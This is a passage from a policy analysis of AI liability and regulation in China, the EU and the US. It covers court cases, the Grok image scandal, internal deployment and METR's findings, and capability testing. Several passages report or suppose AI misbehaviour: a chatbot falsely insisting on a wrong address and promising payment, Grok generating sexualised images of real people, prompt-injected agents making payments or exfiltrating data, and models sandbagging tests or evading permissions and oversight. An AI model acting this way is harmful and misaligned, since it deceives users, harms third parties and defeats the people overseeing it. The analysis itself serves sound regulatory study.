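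The defendant in Guangzhou ran a website that used another company's image model through an API to generate pictures for users, as Birch does with Alder's model. The company holding the Chinese rights to Ultraman sued after finding that the site generated pictures of him on request. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator liable for reproducing and adapting the character. It treated the operator as a provider under the Interim Measures, even though the model was someone else's. It also found the operator careless, because the site had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringing other people's rights and did not label its pictures clearly.

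The rights holder asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000. It also asked for the Ultraman material to be removed from the training data, but the court refused because the operator had not trained the model. The operator instead had to filter requests until ordinary prompts about Ultraman stopped producing him, which it was able to do. The filter did not affect other websites calling the same model, which could keep drawing Ultraman until somebody sued them too.

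In the Hangzhou case, the platform had adapted an open-source image model and put it online. Users could upload pictures to train a LoRA, a small add-on file that teaches a model a particular character or style. Some made Ultraman add-ons, which other users used to make their own pictures. The Hangzhou Internet Court decided in September 2024 that the users had supplied the infringing material and that the platform had helped them. It ordered the platform to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the decision that December.

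The Hangzhou platform was liable because it should have known about the infringement. Ultraman is famous, the pictures and add-ons were easy to find on the site, and the platform made money from the service. A similar platform might have had a good defence if the character had been obscure and hard to find among thousands of files. The court made the duty depend on what the platform could have noticed with little effort, which is close to the economists' test.

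The rights holder did not sue the developer of the underlying model in either case, so the rulings do not show whether a developer would have been liable. Leaving the division of duties to lawsuits has this weakness in general, because a court can choose only among the defendants before it, and the plaintiff will normally sue the company whose name is on the website. In the Guangzhou case, the model's supplier might have been able to block Ultraman for all its customers at once, for little more than the operator spent on blocking him on its own service.

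### The Supreme People's Court's Opinion

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, gave judges national guidance in its 24-article *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (Opinion on AI disputes). Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinion is a judicial policy document, so it does not create new law or formally interpret existing law, though it has considerable authority in practice.

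Under Article 2, courts should divide responsibility reasonably among developers, providers and users. They should take into account that general and specialised models, and open and closed ones, differ in how far risks spread and how much control anyone has. Article 3 makes fault the normal basis for liability, unless a statute provides otherwise. To judge fault, a court considers the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, and the likely scale of harm. It also considers what developers and providers did to prevent the harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

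The legal scholar Sun Haoliang (孙昊亮, 2026) explains in *规则转译* that self-driving cars and other physical AI products come under product liability because they can injure people directly, while generative AI mainly outputs information. In the EU, by contrast, the revised directive described earlier may impose strict liability for a defective chatbot.

A recent case partly shows what counts as fault when a chatbot gives false information. In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. According to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, the app then produced text insisting that the address was right, promising 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and inviting the user to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the company had met its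 duty of care by using common industry techniques to improve accuracy and by warning users about mistakes. The company had built both the model and the app, so the court did not have to divide the blame.

#### The duty to act after notice

Article 7 of the Opinion lets people notify the provider of a generative AI service if the service's output violates their reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. The notice comes with initial evidence and proof of identity. If the provider then fails to act promptly, for example by ceasing to generate the content, it is liable for the harm. If a user maliciously induced the output, for example with an infringing prompt, the user is liable. The provider may be liable too if it was notified and did not take measures such as blocking the prompt.

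Zhou Jiahai (周加海), who heads the court's research office, gives the reason in CCTV News's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026). A provider cannot predict what everyone will type or examine every answer in advance, but it can act once somebody points out a problem. The same rule, often called a safe harbour, already protects websites that host other people's posts. According to the court newspaper's *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026), the drafters thought the two situations were similar enough to apply the rule by analogy.

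The analogy between a chatbot and a forum is imperfect, because a chatbot composes its own answers while a forum stores what users wrote. It also fits awkwardly with the Interim Measures, since Birch now has something like a publisher's duties to the CAC but something like a host's duties in a lawsuit. The two sets of duties can coexist, because a regulator may reasonably require precautions whose occasional failure should not lead to damages.

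Suppose Birch's chatbot falsely tells users that a schoolteacher has been convicted of theft. The teacher sends Birch a screenshot and her identity details, and Birch blocks the claim. If the error comes from Alder's weights, other apps may be repeating it. Article 7 does not specify whether a company that only sells API access counts as a service provider, but Xu Wei (徐伟, 2026), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, uses the term broadly enough to include developers. If courts did the same, the teacher could notify Alder once instead of finding every app. Otherwise, she would depend on Birch to pass on her complaint.

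Waiting for notice works badly when the victim doesn't know what has happened. The teacher may never learn what the chatbot says about her in private conversations, and a girl whose chatbot praises her for not eating is unlikely to send in evidence and an identity card. Members of the court's judicial committee partly addressed this problem by saying that courts may still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes an online service liable if it knew or should have known of a violation and did nothing. Once Birch's staff had seen the fault, Birch could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody had complained, and neither could Alder once it had received Birch's report.

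Article 8 covers injunctions for urgent cases. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video can ask a court to order the user to stop, and to order the social network and the AI service to take measures, before the harm becomes irreparable. In China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University says such an order can be the most effective remedy when a full lawsuit would end too late, though it must not go further than necessary.

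#### Where developers and providers differ

For copyright, the Opinion tells courts to match responsibility to each party's control and duty of care. The considerations listed by Li Jian (李剑), a senior judge, in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) include the technology and business model, each party's part in producing the content, who supplied the relevant training data, what precautions the parties took and how they profited. In the Hangzhou Ultraman case, these would suggest that the users who uploaded the pictures share responsibility with the platform.

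The copyright owner must first show that the AI produced the content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement then has the extra burden of producing evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. Li's reason is that outsiders cannot get this evidence. The rule makes it riskier for developers to keep poor records, which is useful well beyond copyright.

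If open-source developers provide "some code modules" for AI development free of charge and publicly explain the modules' functions and security risks, a court may find them not liable for what others do with the modules. According to Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), the drafters reasoned that these developers earn nothing from the licence and generally cannot control later use.

Billions of trained weights may not count as a "code module". If they do, the developer still has to describe the risks, and the lawyer You Yunting (游云庭, 2026) doubts that the leading Chinese developers do so adequately. The licences for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B disclaim responsibility without explaining the models' functions or dangers. However, the Opinion does not seem to require the explanation to be in the licence, so a thorough model card might be enough.

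If Alder can earn an exemption through disclosure, it has a reason to describe a danger before it publishes the weights, but much less reason to remove the danger. Such an exemption may be acceptable for copyright, where the owner can still sue the person who made the copies, but it would be a poor rule for dangers that only Alder could have prevented.

### Grok and one company with both kinds of control

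Different companies controlled different parts of the chain in the Ultraman cases, but one group controlled nearly all of it in the case of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI, which had owned the social network X since March 2025, trained the model, ran the Grok app and website, and let people use Grok inside X, where it posted its answers publicly.

In late December 2025 X made it easy to edit other people's photographs with Grok, and users began asking it to show women in bikinis or wearing less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

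xAI did not have to ask another company for information or for a repair. The requests and the results were on its own network for anyone to see, and it could change the model, the filters and the posting rules. On 9 January it limited image generation through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, which left the separate Grok app open to others. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account there would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers or anyone else. In early February, Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from the Grok chatbot in most of their tests, even after saying that the people shown had not consented.

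| Who | Target | Action in 2026 | Reach or early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | X | Urgent contact on 5 January; formal investigation on 12 January | Covered X, but not the creation of images in the separate Grok service |
| European Commission | X | Order to keep documents on 8 January; formal proceedings on 26 January | Examined whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok |
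| Indonesia | Grok | Blocked on 10 January | Access restored, with conditions, on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Grok | Restricted on 11 January | Access restored on 23 January, after X added safeguards |
| California's attorney general | xAI | Investigation on 14 January; letter demanding that it stop on 16 January | Aimed at the developer directly |
| Apple and Google | X and Grok apps | Left both in their stores, although three US senators had asked on 9 January for their removal | New installations continued |

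Australia's online safety regulator also opened an inquiry in January, and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over sexualised images of herself, according to Merits & Tree. A European privacy regulator began investigating X in February. Merits & Tree also report that 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated images.

It is hard to say which of these actions led xAI to adopt the broader restriction, which came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, four days after Indonesia's block and on the same day as California's announcement. The blocks were the fastest official measures and gave the company an immediate reason to act, but they also cut off people who used Grok for homework. The British and European investigations can lead to large fines and lasting changes, but they had barely begun when Indonesia restored access.

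Ofcom's difficulty came from which services the law covers. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and content that users share with each other, so Ofcom could examine X for the images that spread there. It said it could not examine the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. Ofcom's power therefore depended on which product the user had opened, even though the same company could make the same picture with the same model through either one. A duty on whoever offers the generation service, like China's, would have covered both.

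The app stores knew about the problem by early January, since newspapers had covered it widely. But their main tool was to remove either X, along with all its lawful posts, or the Grok app, which would leave the website working. Their restraint is understandable, though a threat to remove an app can work even if the store never carries it out.

The case also shows a limit of the economists' argument. xAI was plainly the company that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, yet it took about two weeks to apply a restriction that it could have applied before launch. If a harm falls on strangers and the feature causing it attracts users, a company has no reason to stop it, even at low cost, unless the law requires it to or it is likely to have to pay for the damage.

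### Why the bill alone is not enough

Some people would rely on liability alone. If companies have to pay for the harm they cause, each will take the precautions that are worth taking, and no regulator has to guess in advance what those are. This is attractive in a field that changes every few months. Courts can also deal with harms that no legislature foresaw, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never have published.

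The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when liability works. It works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, but badly when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. AI developers do know more than regulators, which favours liability, but the other two conditions count against it.

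Let Alder be worth €5 billion, and let there be one chance in a thousand each year that its model enables an attack doing €200 billion of damage. The expected harm is €200 million a year. But Alder cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only €5 million:

0.001 × €200 billion = €200 million

0.001 × €5 billion = €5 million

A precaution that costs €20 million a year and halves the risk would save society €100 million a year but Alder only €2.5 million, so a company guided only by liability would reject it. Compulsory insurance would help up to the policy limit, and insurers would ask useful questions. But no payment can compensate people who die, and no insurer would readily cover €200 billion for an event with no history on which to base a premium.

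The chance of escaping a lawsuit has a similar effect on smaller harms. If only one victim in 20 can prove what happened, a company expects to pay €50,000 for every €1 million of harm. A court could in theory multiply the damages by 20, but it would have to know how many victims never came forward. The trend in China is toward small awards. Xu argues that damages against generative AI providers should generally be low, because the fault is usually negligence and each answer reaches few people. He would also exclude harm that follows when somebody spreads the answer further. This may be fair to the provider in a single case, but it means a large company could treat occasional awards of the size in the Ultraman cases as an ordinary expense.

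Tracing is even harder with downloaded models and with agents. A victim may be unable to show which downloaded model an attacker used. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes agents from different organisations working together, which may make it hard for investigators to identify the person legally responsible for any one act. It warns that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage the liability or insure against it. It proposes a registry linking each agent to a legal person, which would itself be a form of regulation.

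A developer can still be sued over something that happened before a model's launch. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing very capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. OpenAI had confirmed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, but a developer that did not recognise or admit its model's involvement would be much harder to sue.

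Fault-based liability also needs a standard of care, which often comes from regulation. The Guangzhou court found the website careless by comparing its conduct with the Interim Measures. In the case of the wrong campus address, the Hangzhou court relied partly on what other AI companies commonly did, which is a weak test if the whole industry is careless. Courts can demand more than common practice. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, though few tugs carried them then. But those judges knew what a radio was and what it cost. A judge deciding whether Alder should have run another month of tests for cyberattack skills would have much less to go on, unless a regulator had already said which tests a careful developer runs.

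## Whether duties triggered by public launch reach frontier risks

A careful developer tests a model for frontier risks before outsiders can use it, and often while its own staff are already using it. China's Interim Measures do not apply during that time, because their duties begin only when a service is offered to the public. This matters because some frontier risks may arise before the public has access, or in models that are never released.

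### Use before launch

Suppose Alder finishes training its next model in January and launches a chatbot based on it in July. In between, Alder's engineers use the model to write code, design experiments and help build its successor. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, the use of a system for real work only inside the organisation that made it.

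A model could realistically be available inside a company for six months before its public launch. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. A company can also keep a model internal and never release it.

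The internal version may be more dangerous than the public one. Kwon and Casper note that developers often keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. An internal model may also have permission to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Alder can, however, supervise internal use more closely than public use, because it knows everyone who uses the internal model and owns the computers the model runs on. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it does. Models have also caused harm outside a company during testing before launch.

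A rule triggered by public launch can also miss a model offered only to selected customers. The Chinese developer MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them separately to a few research institutions in China, as Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks and had combined software flaws to attack the company's systems. Filing would examine the restricted public version, and the version with these dangerous abilities would probably fall outside the Measures.

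### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI models can be put to important use before release comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates them. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

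To investigate whether AI was speeding up AI research, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models had improved on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

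*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

If Alder's research sped up by the same amount, its six months of internal use would contain a year's progress at the old rate. They would contain about eight months' progress if research ran at 1.3 times the old rate, and 18 months' if it ran at three times. A regulator watching only public products could easily miss this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump, with ordinary growth before and after it, could still explain the scores of Anthropic's public models. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

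These findings mostly concern tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence.

Faster research is also not the same as harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

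### What the rules require before launch

The Interim Measures would require nothing of Alder between January and July. California's fullest duties would apply in that period if Alder and its new model were large enough. Before using the model extensively inside the company, Alder would have to explain in its safety framework how it had assessed and reduced the risks, and why it thought that was enough. The framework would also have to address the risk that a model gets round the company's internal oversight, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* would also require Alder to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

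Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in the law. It does not define "extensively", so Alder could argue that 40 engineers trying out a model do not count. The state receives summaries, normally every quarter, without the underlying test results, and nobody independently verifies the summaries. The law also doesn't specify which changes to an internal model require an earlier update. If progress has doubled in speed, as much now happens in a quarter as used to happen in half a year. The law's protection for whistleblowers may be its most useful check, because an employee could report that a summary was misleading.

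New York's law addresses internal use in similar terms. It also requires developers to register, which helps the state find them, but Kwon and Casper note that it does not protect whistleblowers. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would direct officials to evaluate scheming and loss of control, but its enforcement provisions would apply only when a company releases a system externally.

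The position in the EU is less certain. Alder will usually have notified the Commission of the model well before launch. If Alder has signed the Code of Practice, it must also have a safety framework and report serious incidents throughout the model's life. But Alder does not have to submit its detailed report on the model until it places the model on the market.

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies to providers that put a system into service, including for their own use, and can also apply where a system's output is used in the EU. But it exempts models and systems made solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market or enters service. Alder could plausibly call an experiment on a new training method scientific research, but it would have more trouble saying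 the same of a model that writes the code for its commercial API.

Recital 97 of the Act's preamble suggests that the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether designing Alder's next commercial model is "essential" to a product that doesn't exist yet.

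The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so Alder must assess that ability for its report at launch. By then, Alder may have been using it for six months.

| Stage | China's Interim Measures | EU rules for models with systemic risk | California's rules for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No duty | Notification and a safety framework | A published safety framework |
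| Extensive use by the developer's staff | No duty | Coverage disputed; framework and incident reports under the Code | Risk assessment before use, then regular summaries to the state |
| Supply to a few selected companies | Probably no duty | Full duties, including a report on the model | Framework and a report on the model |
| Public launch | Filing, if the service can sway public opinion | Full duties, including a report on the model | Framework and a report on the model |

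Regulators in other industries step in before launch. Kwon and Casper cite American nuclear plants, which have inspectors on site, and drug companies, which submit their plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin trials. Both comparisons are imperfect, because a nuclear plant stays in one place and a drug trial has a written plan, while an AI laboratory may change its internal model every week.

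### What the filing tests leave out

Even at launch, China's filing tests examine frontier risks only indirectly. A model that gave its tester a recipe for nerve gas could fail the content test, because the list of 31 risks includes terrorism and anything else the law prohibits. But the test measures only the model's answers to the tester, and a model that refuses a direct request may still be able to help a chemist who disguises it. Nobody has to test whether the model can break into a network, copy itself or deceive the people overseeing it.

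TC260 had already considered some of these dangers in February 2024, in the technical document from which the national standard developed. According to Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, this document advised providers to pay close attention to deception, self-replication, self-modification and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons. It gave no concrete tests for these risks. Neither the first draft of the standard, in May 2024, nor the final list of 31 risks names them.

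The omission fits official priorities at the time. In November 2025, CAICT, a state research institute, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, though it would be very severe. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the institute also observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus on domestic law, policy and values.

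Chinese regulators paid more attention to these dangers in 2026. In the spring TC260 published a 90-page report on agents. AI Safety China describes the report as mainly concerned with near-term problems such as data leaks, though it also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In May the CAC and other agencies told developers in guidelines to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

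In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models that covers concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, and TC260's Framework 3.0 followed that month. So far these steps amount to guidance, research and planning, and filing is still based on the 2025 standard.

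### Adding capability tests to the filing

Hogue-Spears argues that China could extend the filing to dangerous abilities by writing new standards, without a new legal theory. The Interim Measures don't specify what the security assessment must contain, so TC260 could change its contents by rewriting the standard. Under this approach, developers would disclose a model's advanced abilities to carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously. They would face tighter controls when they retrained the model or connected it to new tools, and the authorities could set conditions on who may use it. Ng made a similar suggestion in 2024 about testing whether models can help with biological weapons.

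The proposal could use existing offices, forms and inspection powers, and some developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, already produce the evidence it would need. A new standard could take a while, since the current one took effect 21 months after the technical document it was based on. But TC260 could issue another technical document in the meantime. Providers largely followed the first one in their assessments before the standard was ready.

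Critics of the idea can reply that reading answers and measuring abilities are different jobs.

| | Content test | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the answer contain prohibited material? | Can the model complete a dangerous task? |
| Evidence | A large sample of answers | Completed tasks, such as a break-in on a simulated network |
| Result that matters | The average | The best result a skilled tester can get |
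| Effect of a refusal | The model passes that question | The tester has to find a way past it |
| Testers | Trained reviewers and software | Security specialists, biologists and chemists |

The pass marks show why one kind of test cannot simply absorb the other. The standard accepts bad answers to 10% of questions. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which is also 10%. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

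1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A failure rate that is tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers would therefore be far too high for break-ins.

A weak result is also harder to interpret in a capability evaluation. The model may lack the ability, the tester may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Skill at spotting illegal content would not particularly help an official tell these explanations apart.

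This is a good argument for using different assessors, but not for rejecting the proposal. The authorities could require a report from a qualified laboratory, much as a building inspector relies on an engineer's calculations. It would make sense to start with cyberattacks, because a tester can see whether an attack worked and China already has people who do this testing. In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and it rated two of the models high risk. Biology would be harder, because a realistic test could itself produce dangerous instructions.

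Better tests would not change when the filing applies, so it would still not cover internal use. The filing also covers only services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, so it might not cover a specialist model that designs proteins for laboratories. Closing these gaps would probably require amending the Measures or passing a new law. Zhou Hui (周辉), a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, legal power under strict conditions to suspend the development as well as the deployment of AI that poses extreme risks.

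### Agents and the operator's permissions

The growth of agents gives supporters of service-level duties a new argument. A chatbot's bad advice usually causes harm only if a person follows it, whereas an agent can act on its own mistake. The damage depends heavily on what the agent's operator has allowed it to do.

Suppose Birch turns its companion into an assistant that reads email and pays bills. Criminals send 10,000 emails, each with a hidden instruction to transfer €900, and Alder's model follows one in every hundred. If Birch lets the assistant pay anyone, its users lose €90,000. If Birch makes users approve each payment to a new recipient, and they wrongly approve one in ten, they lose €9,000. Alder could reduce the loss by the same amount if its model followed only one in every thousand hidden instructions, but that might take months of research, while Birch could add the approval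 step in a few days.

Monitoring matters for a similar reason. An agent might open a customer list, compress it and upload it to an outside address. Each step is ordinary office work, but the sequence could be a backup or a theft. Birch knows which addresses belong to its backup service, but Alder may not, because it sees only requests to its API.

*Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment that shows how much the setting can matter. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its offices, where it lost money and sold novelty metal cubes below cost. The office shop's results improved substantially with newer models and better oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO". But when the same system ran a shop at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An operator watching from day to day is more likely to notice such mistakes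 than a regulator making intermittent checks, which *Regulating AI Agents* concludes are poorly suited to agents.

Chinese courts may spread responsibility more widely. According to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026), the official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's Opinion says that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of both developers and providers relative to users. This makes sense because Birch can choose sensible permissions only if Alder has told it what the model can do with them. A sufficiently capable agent might also find a way around the permissions.

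The argument supports duties on whoever operates an agent, which differ from duties that begin at public launch. When Alder's research team lets an agent edit code and start training runs, Alder is the operator and needs the same kinds of limits, logs and approvals as Birch. A law could attach these duties to running an agent with dangerous permissions, whether its users are members of the public or Alder's own engineers.

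### Measurements that would decide the matter

Incident reports could show at what stage serious harm begins. California and the EU could record whether the model in each case was in testing, in internal use, available to selected customers or open to the public. If almost all cases began after public launch, even as internal models became much more capable, China's choice to trigger duties at launch would look sensible. A few severe cases before launch would be strong evidence against it. However, companies may fail to notice or report problems that outsiders can't see, so regulators would also need to inspect some companies that had reported nothing.

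Regulators could also repeat METR's work at several developers, with a legal right to see the evidence Anthropic redacted for the public. They would need to know how long companies use models before release, and how far ahead of public models they are. A gap of a year would justify a separate set of duties, but a few weeks hardly would.

Researchers could give the same 20 or 30 models both the national standard's filing tests and a set of capability evaluations. If models with high content scores were often good at cyberattacks, that would show that a filing offers little reassurance about frontier risks. Researchers could also run several models as agents under strict and loose permissions. If permissions explained most of the difference in harm, the main duties should fall on operators. If some models caused serious harm even under strict permissions, their developers would have to fix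 or withhold them before anyone, including the developers' own staff, used them.

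## What each choice costs, and how well it can be enforced

Regulators need money and skilled people to inspect laboratories, repeat tests and watch AI agents at work, and they are short of both. How much of this work their staff can do depends partly on how many companies they have to deal with.

*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent its first formal questions about general-purpose models to more than 30 developers. China has far more services to supervise. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* reports that about 2,353 companies had registered 3,739 tools that generate content by April 2025, and that the list was growing by 250 to 300 entries a month. But about a dozen companies run most of the country's app stores.

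The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, roughly one for each of the 30 developers. A unit of that size would have one person for every 65 of the Chinese companies. China handles the larger number by spreading the work across provincial offices and having companies run the tests themselves.

Overseeing even a short list of companies can take a lot of work. An official can check in minutes whether an app has a filing number, whereas METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to study the pace of research at Anthropic. Repeating that study at 30 developers would take about 18 people a year, which is half the staff of the EU's unit.

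### What China's registers record

The best public evidence on how China's system works in practice is Qian's analysis, in *China's AI Landscape*, of more than 6,000 records dating up to November 2025. One set of records covers models and services offered to the public, including services that use another company's model. The other covers individual functions that generate text, images, audio or video.

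Approval usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three for a service that deploys an existing model. Qian gives these as typical times, without showing a calculation, and warns that cases vary a lot. The records are at least consistent with these estimates, since new deployments jumped about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and newly developed models jumped about six months after the release.

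If Birch spends €40,000 a month on wages and rent, a three-month wait costs it €120,000 before its first customer pays. Alder would worry more about falling behind. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a five-month wait can be as long as that gap.

Developers avoid most of this delay after their first approval, because the registers list families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Qian names ten models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025, which appear in the registers as three entries. Officials intended the algorithm filings to capture updates, but only a few developers refiled theirs in 2022 and 2023.

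This makes the system much less burdensome for developers and much weaker as a check. If each of DeepSeek's three releases on Qian's list had needed its own approval, they would have waited a total of six to fifteen months. But an app store cannot tell from a filing number which version passed the tests. Officials may know more, since the national standard requires a new assessment after an important update and a provincial office could ask for the results. The arrangement also favours established companies, which can release a new model under an old entry while a newcomer waits for approval.

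Qian says the records are not perfectly clean and may miss some entries. They also leave out internal use, military research and services abroad. The number of filings is a poor measure of innovation, too, because some companies may have filed mainly for the money. Dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

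### Whether the rules slow Chinese AI or help it

In late 2023, a few months after the Interim Measures took effect, Qi's *AI in Chains* argued that China's rules could stall its generative AI. Content controls would narrow the training data and make models less capable. Preparing documents and training annotators would take staff away from fixing bugs and releasing new versions, which would hurt small companies most. Users might also stay away, for fear of generating something illegal by accident and having the provider report them.

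Angela Zhang took nearly the opposite view in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She thought the recent rules offered "little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly signalled that the government wanted the industry to grow. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to restrain them. A weak economy and American chip controls had made it even less willing to impose strict rules. Zhang expected this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but warned that it could lead to accidents.

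Qi and Zhang also differ on how hard it is to get a service approved. Qi describes a heavy burden. Zhang calls the assessment a licensing requirement in principle, but ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes her as reporting that many firms now only have to register their assessments with local offices. The article contrasts her view with that of Matt Sheehan, who considers the procedure closer to a licence.

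| Claim | Basis | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Approval takes two to five months | Qian's typical range | Fits the timing of approvals after DeepSeek-R1 |
| The registers miss most updates | The registers themselves | Strong for the public record; officials may see more |
| Provider duties slow adoption and weaken models | Qi's argument from the rules and a draft standard | No stall, though a smaller slowdown is possible |
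| The rules are lenient and favour growth | Zhang's argument from law, politics and economics | Fits 2023 better than 2026 |

Chinese services completed 446 filings in 2025 alone, and China now makes the best open-weight models, so the rules have not stalled the industry. They may still have slowed it, but nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the rules, and the chip shortage would hide a modest effect. Zhang's account fits the softening of the draft in 2023, but not the ban on virtual partners for minors or the sanctions on ByteDance's services in 2026.

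A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper helps explain how the rules could become more lenient, as Zhang observed, and still cost a small company a great deal, as Qi feared. The paper finds that Chinese leaders loosen the rules when they think the country is behind in technology and tighten them when they feel confident. In 2023 they felt behind, and companies such as Baidu lobbied successfully for changes to the draft. The detailed standards that followed gave developers a clearer way to comply but were "still highly burdensome".

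Comparing provinces would give better evidence than either argument. If some provincial offices approve similar services much faster than others, researchers could check whether companies in those provinces launch more products, attract more users or cause more harm.

### Who pays in Europe and America

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying with the rules for high-risk systems would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. These forecasts concern companies that build systems for uses such as recruitment. They do not cover Alder's duties, because the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models.

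Alder's costs would be quite different. Suppose it employs 30 people at €200,000 each to handle the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, and pays outside testers another €4 million. That totals €10 million a year, or 0.5% of its €2 billion turnover. A developer with the same duties and a turnover of €100 million would spend 10%. These figures are invented, but much of this work costs the same whatever the company's size. That is why California reserves its fullest duties for companies with large revenues.

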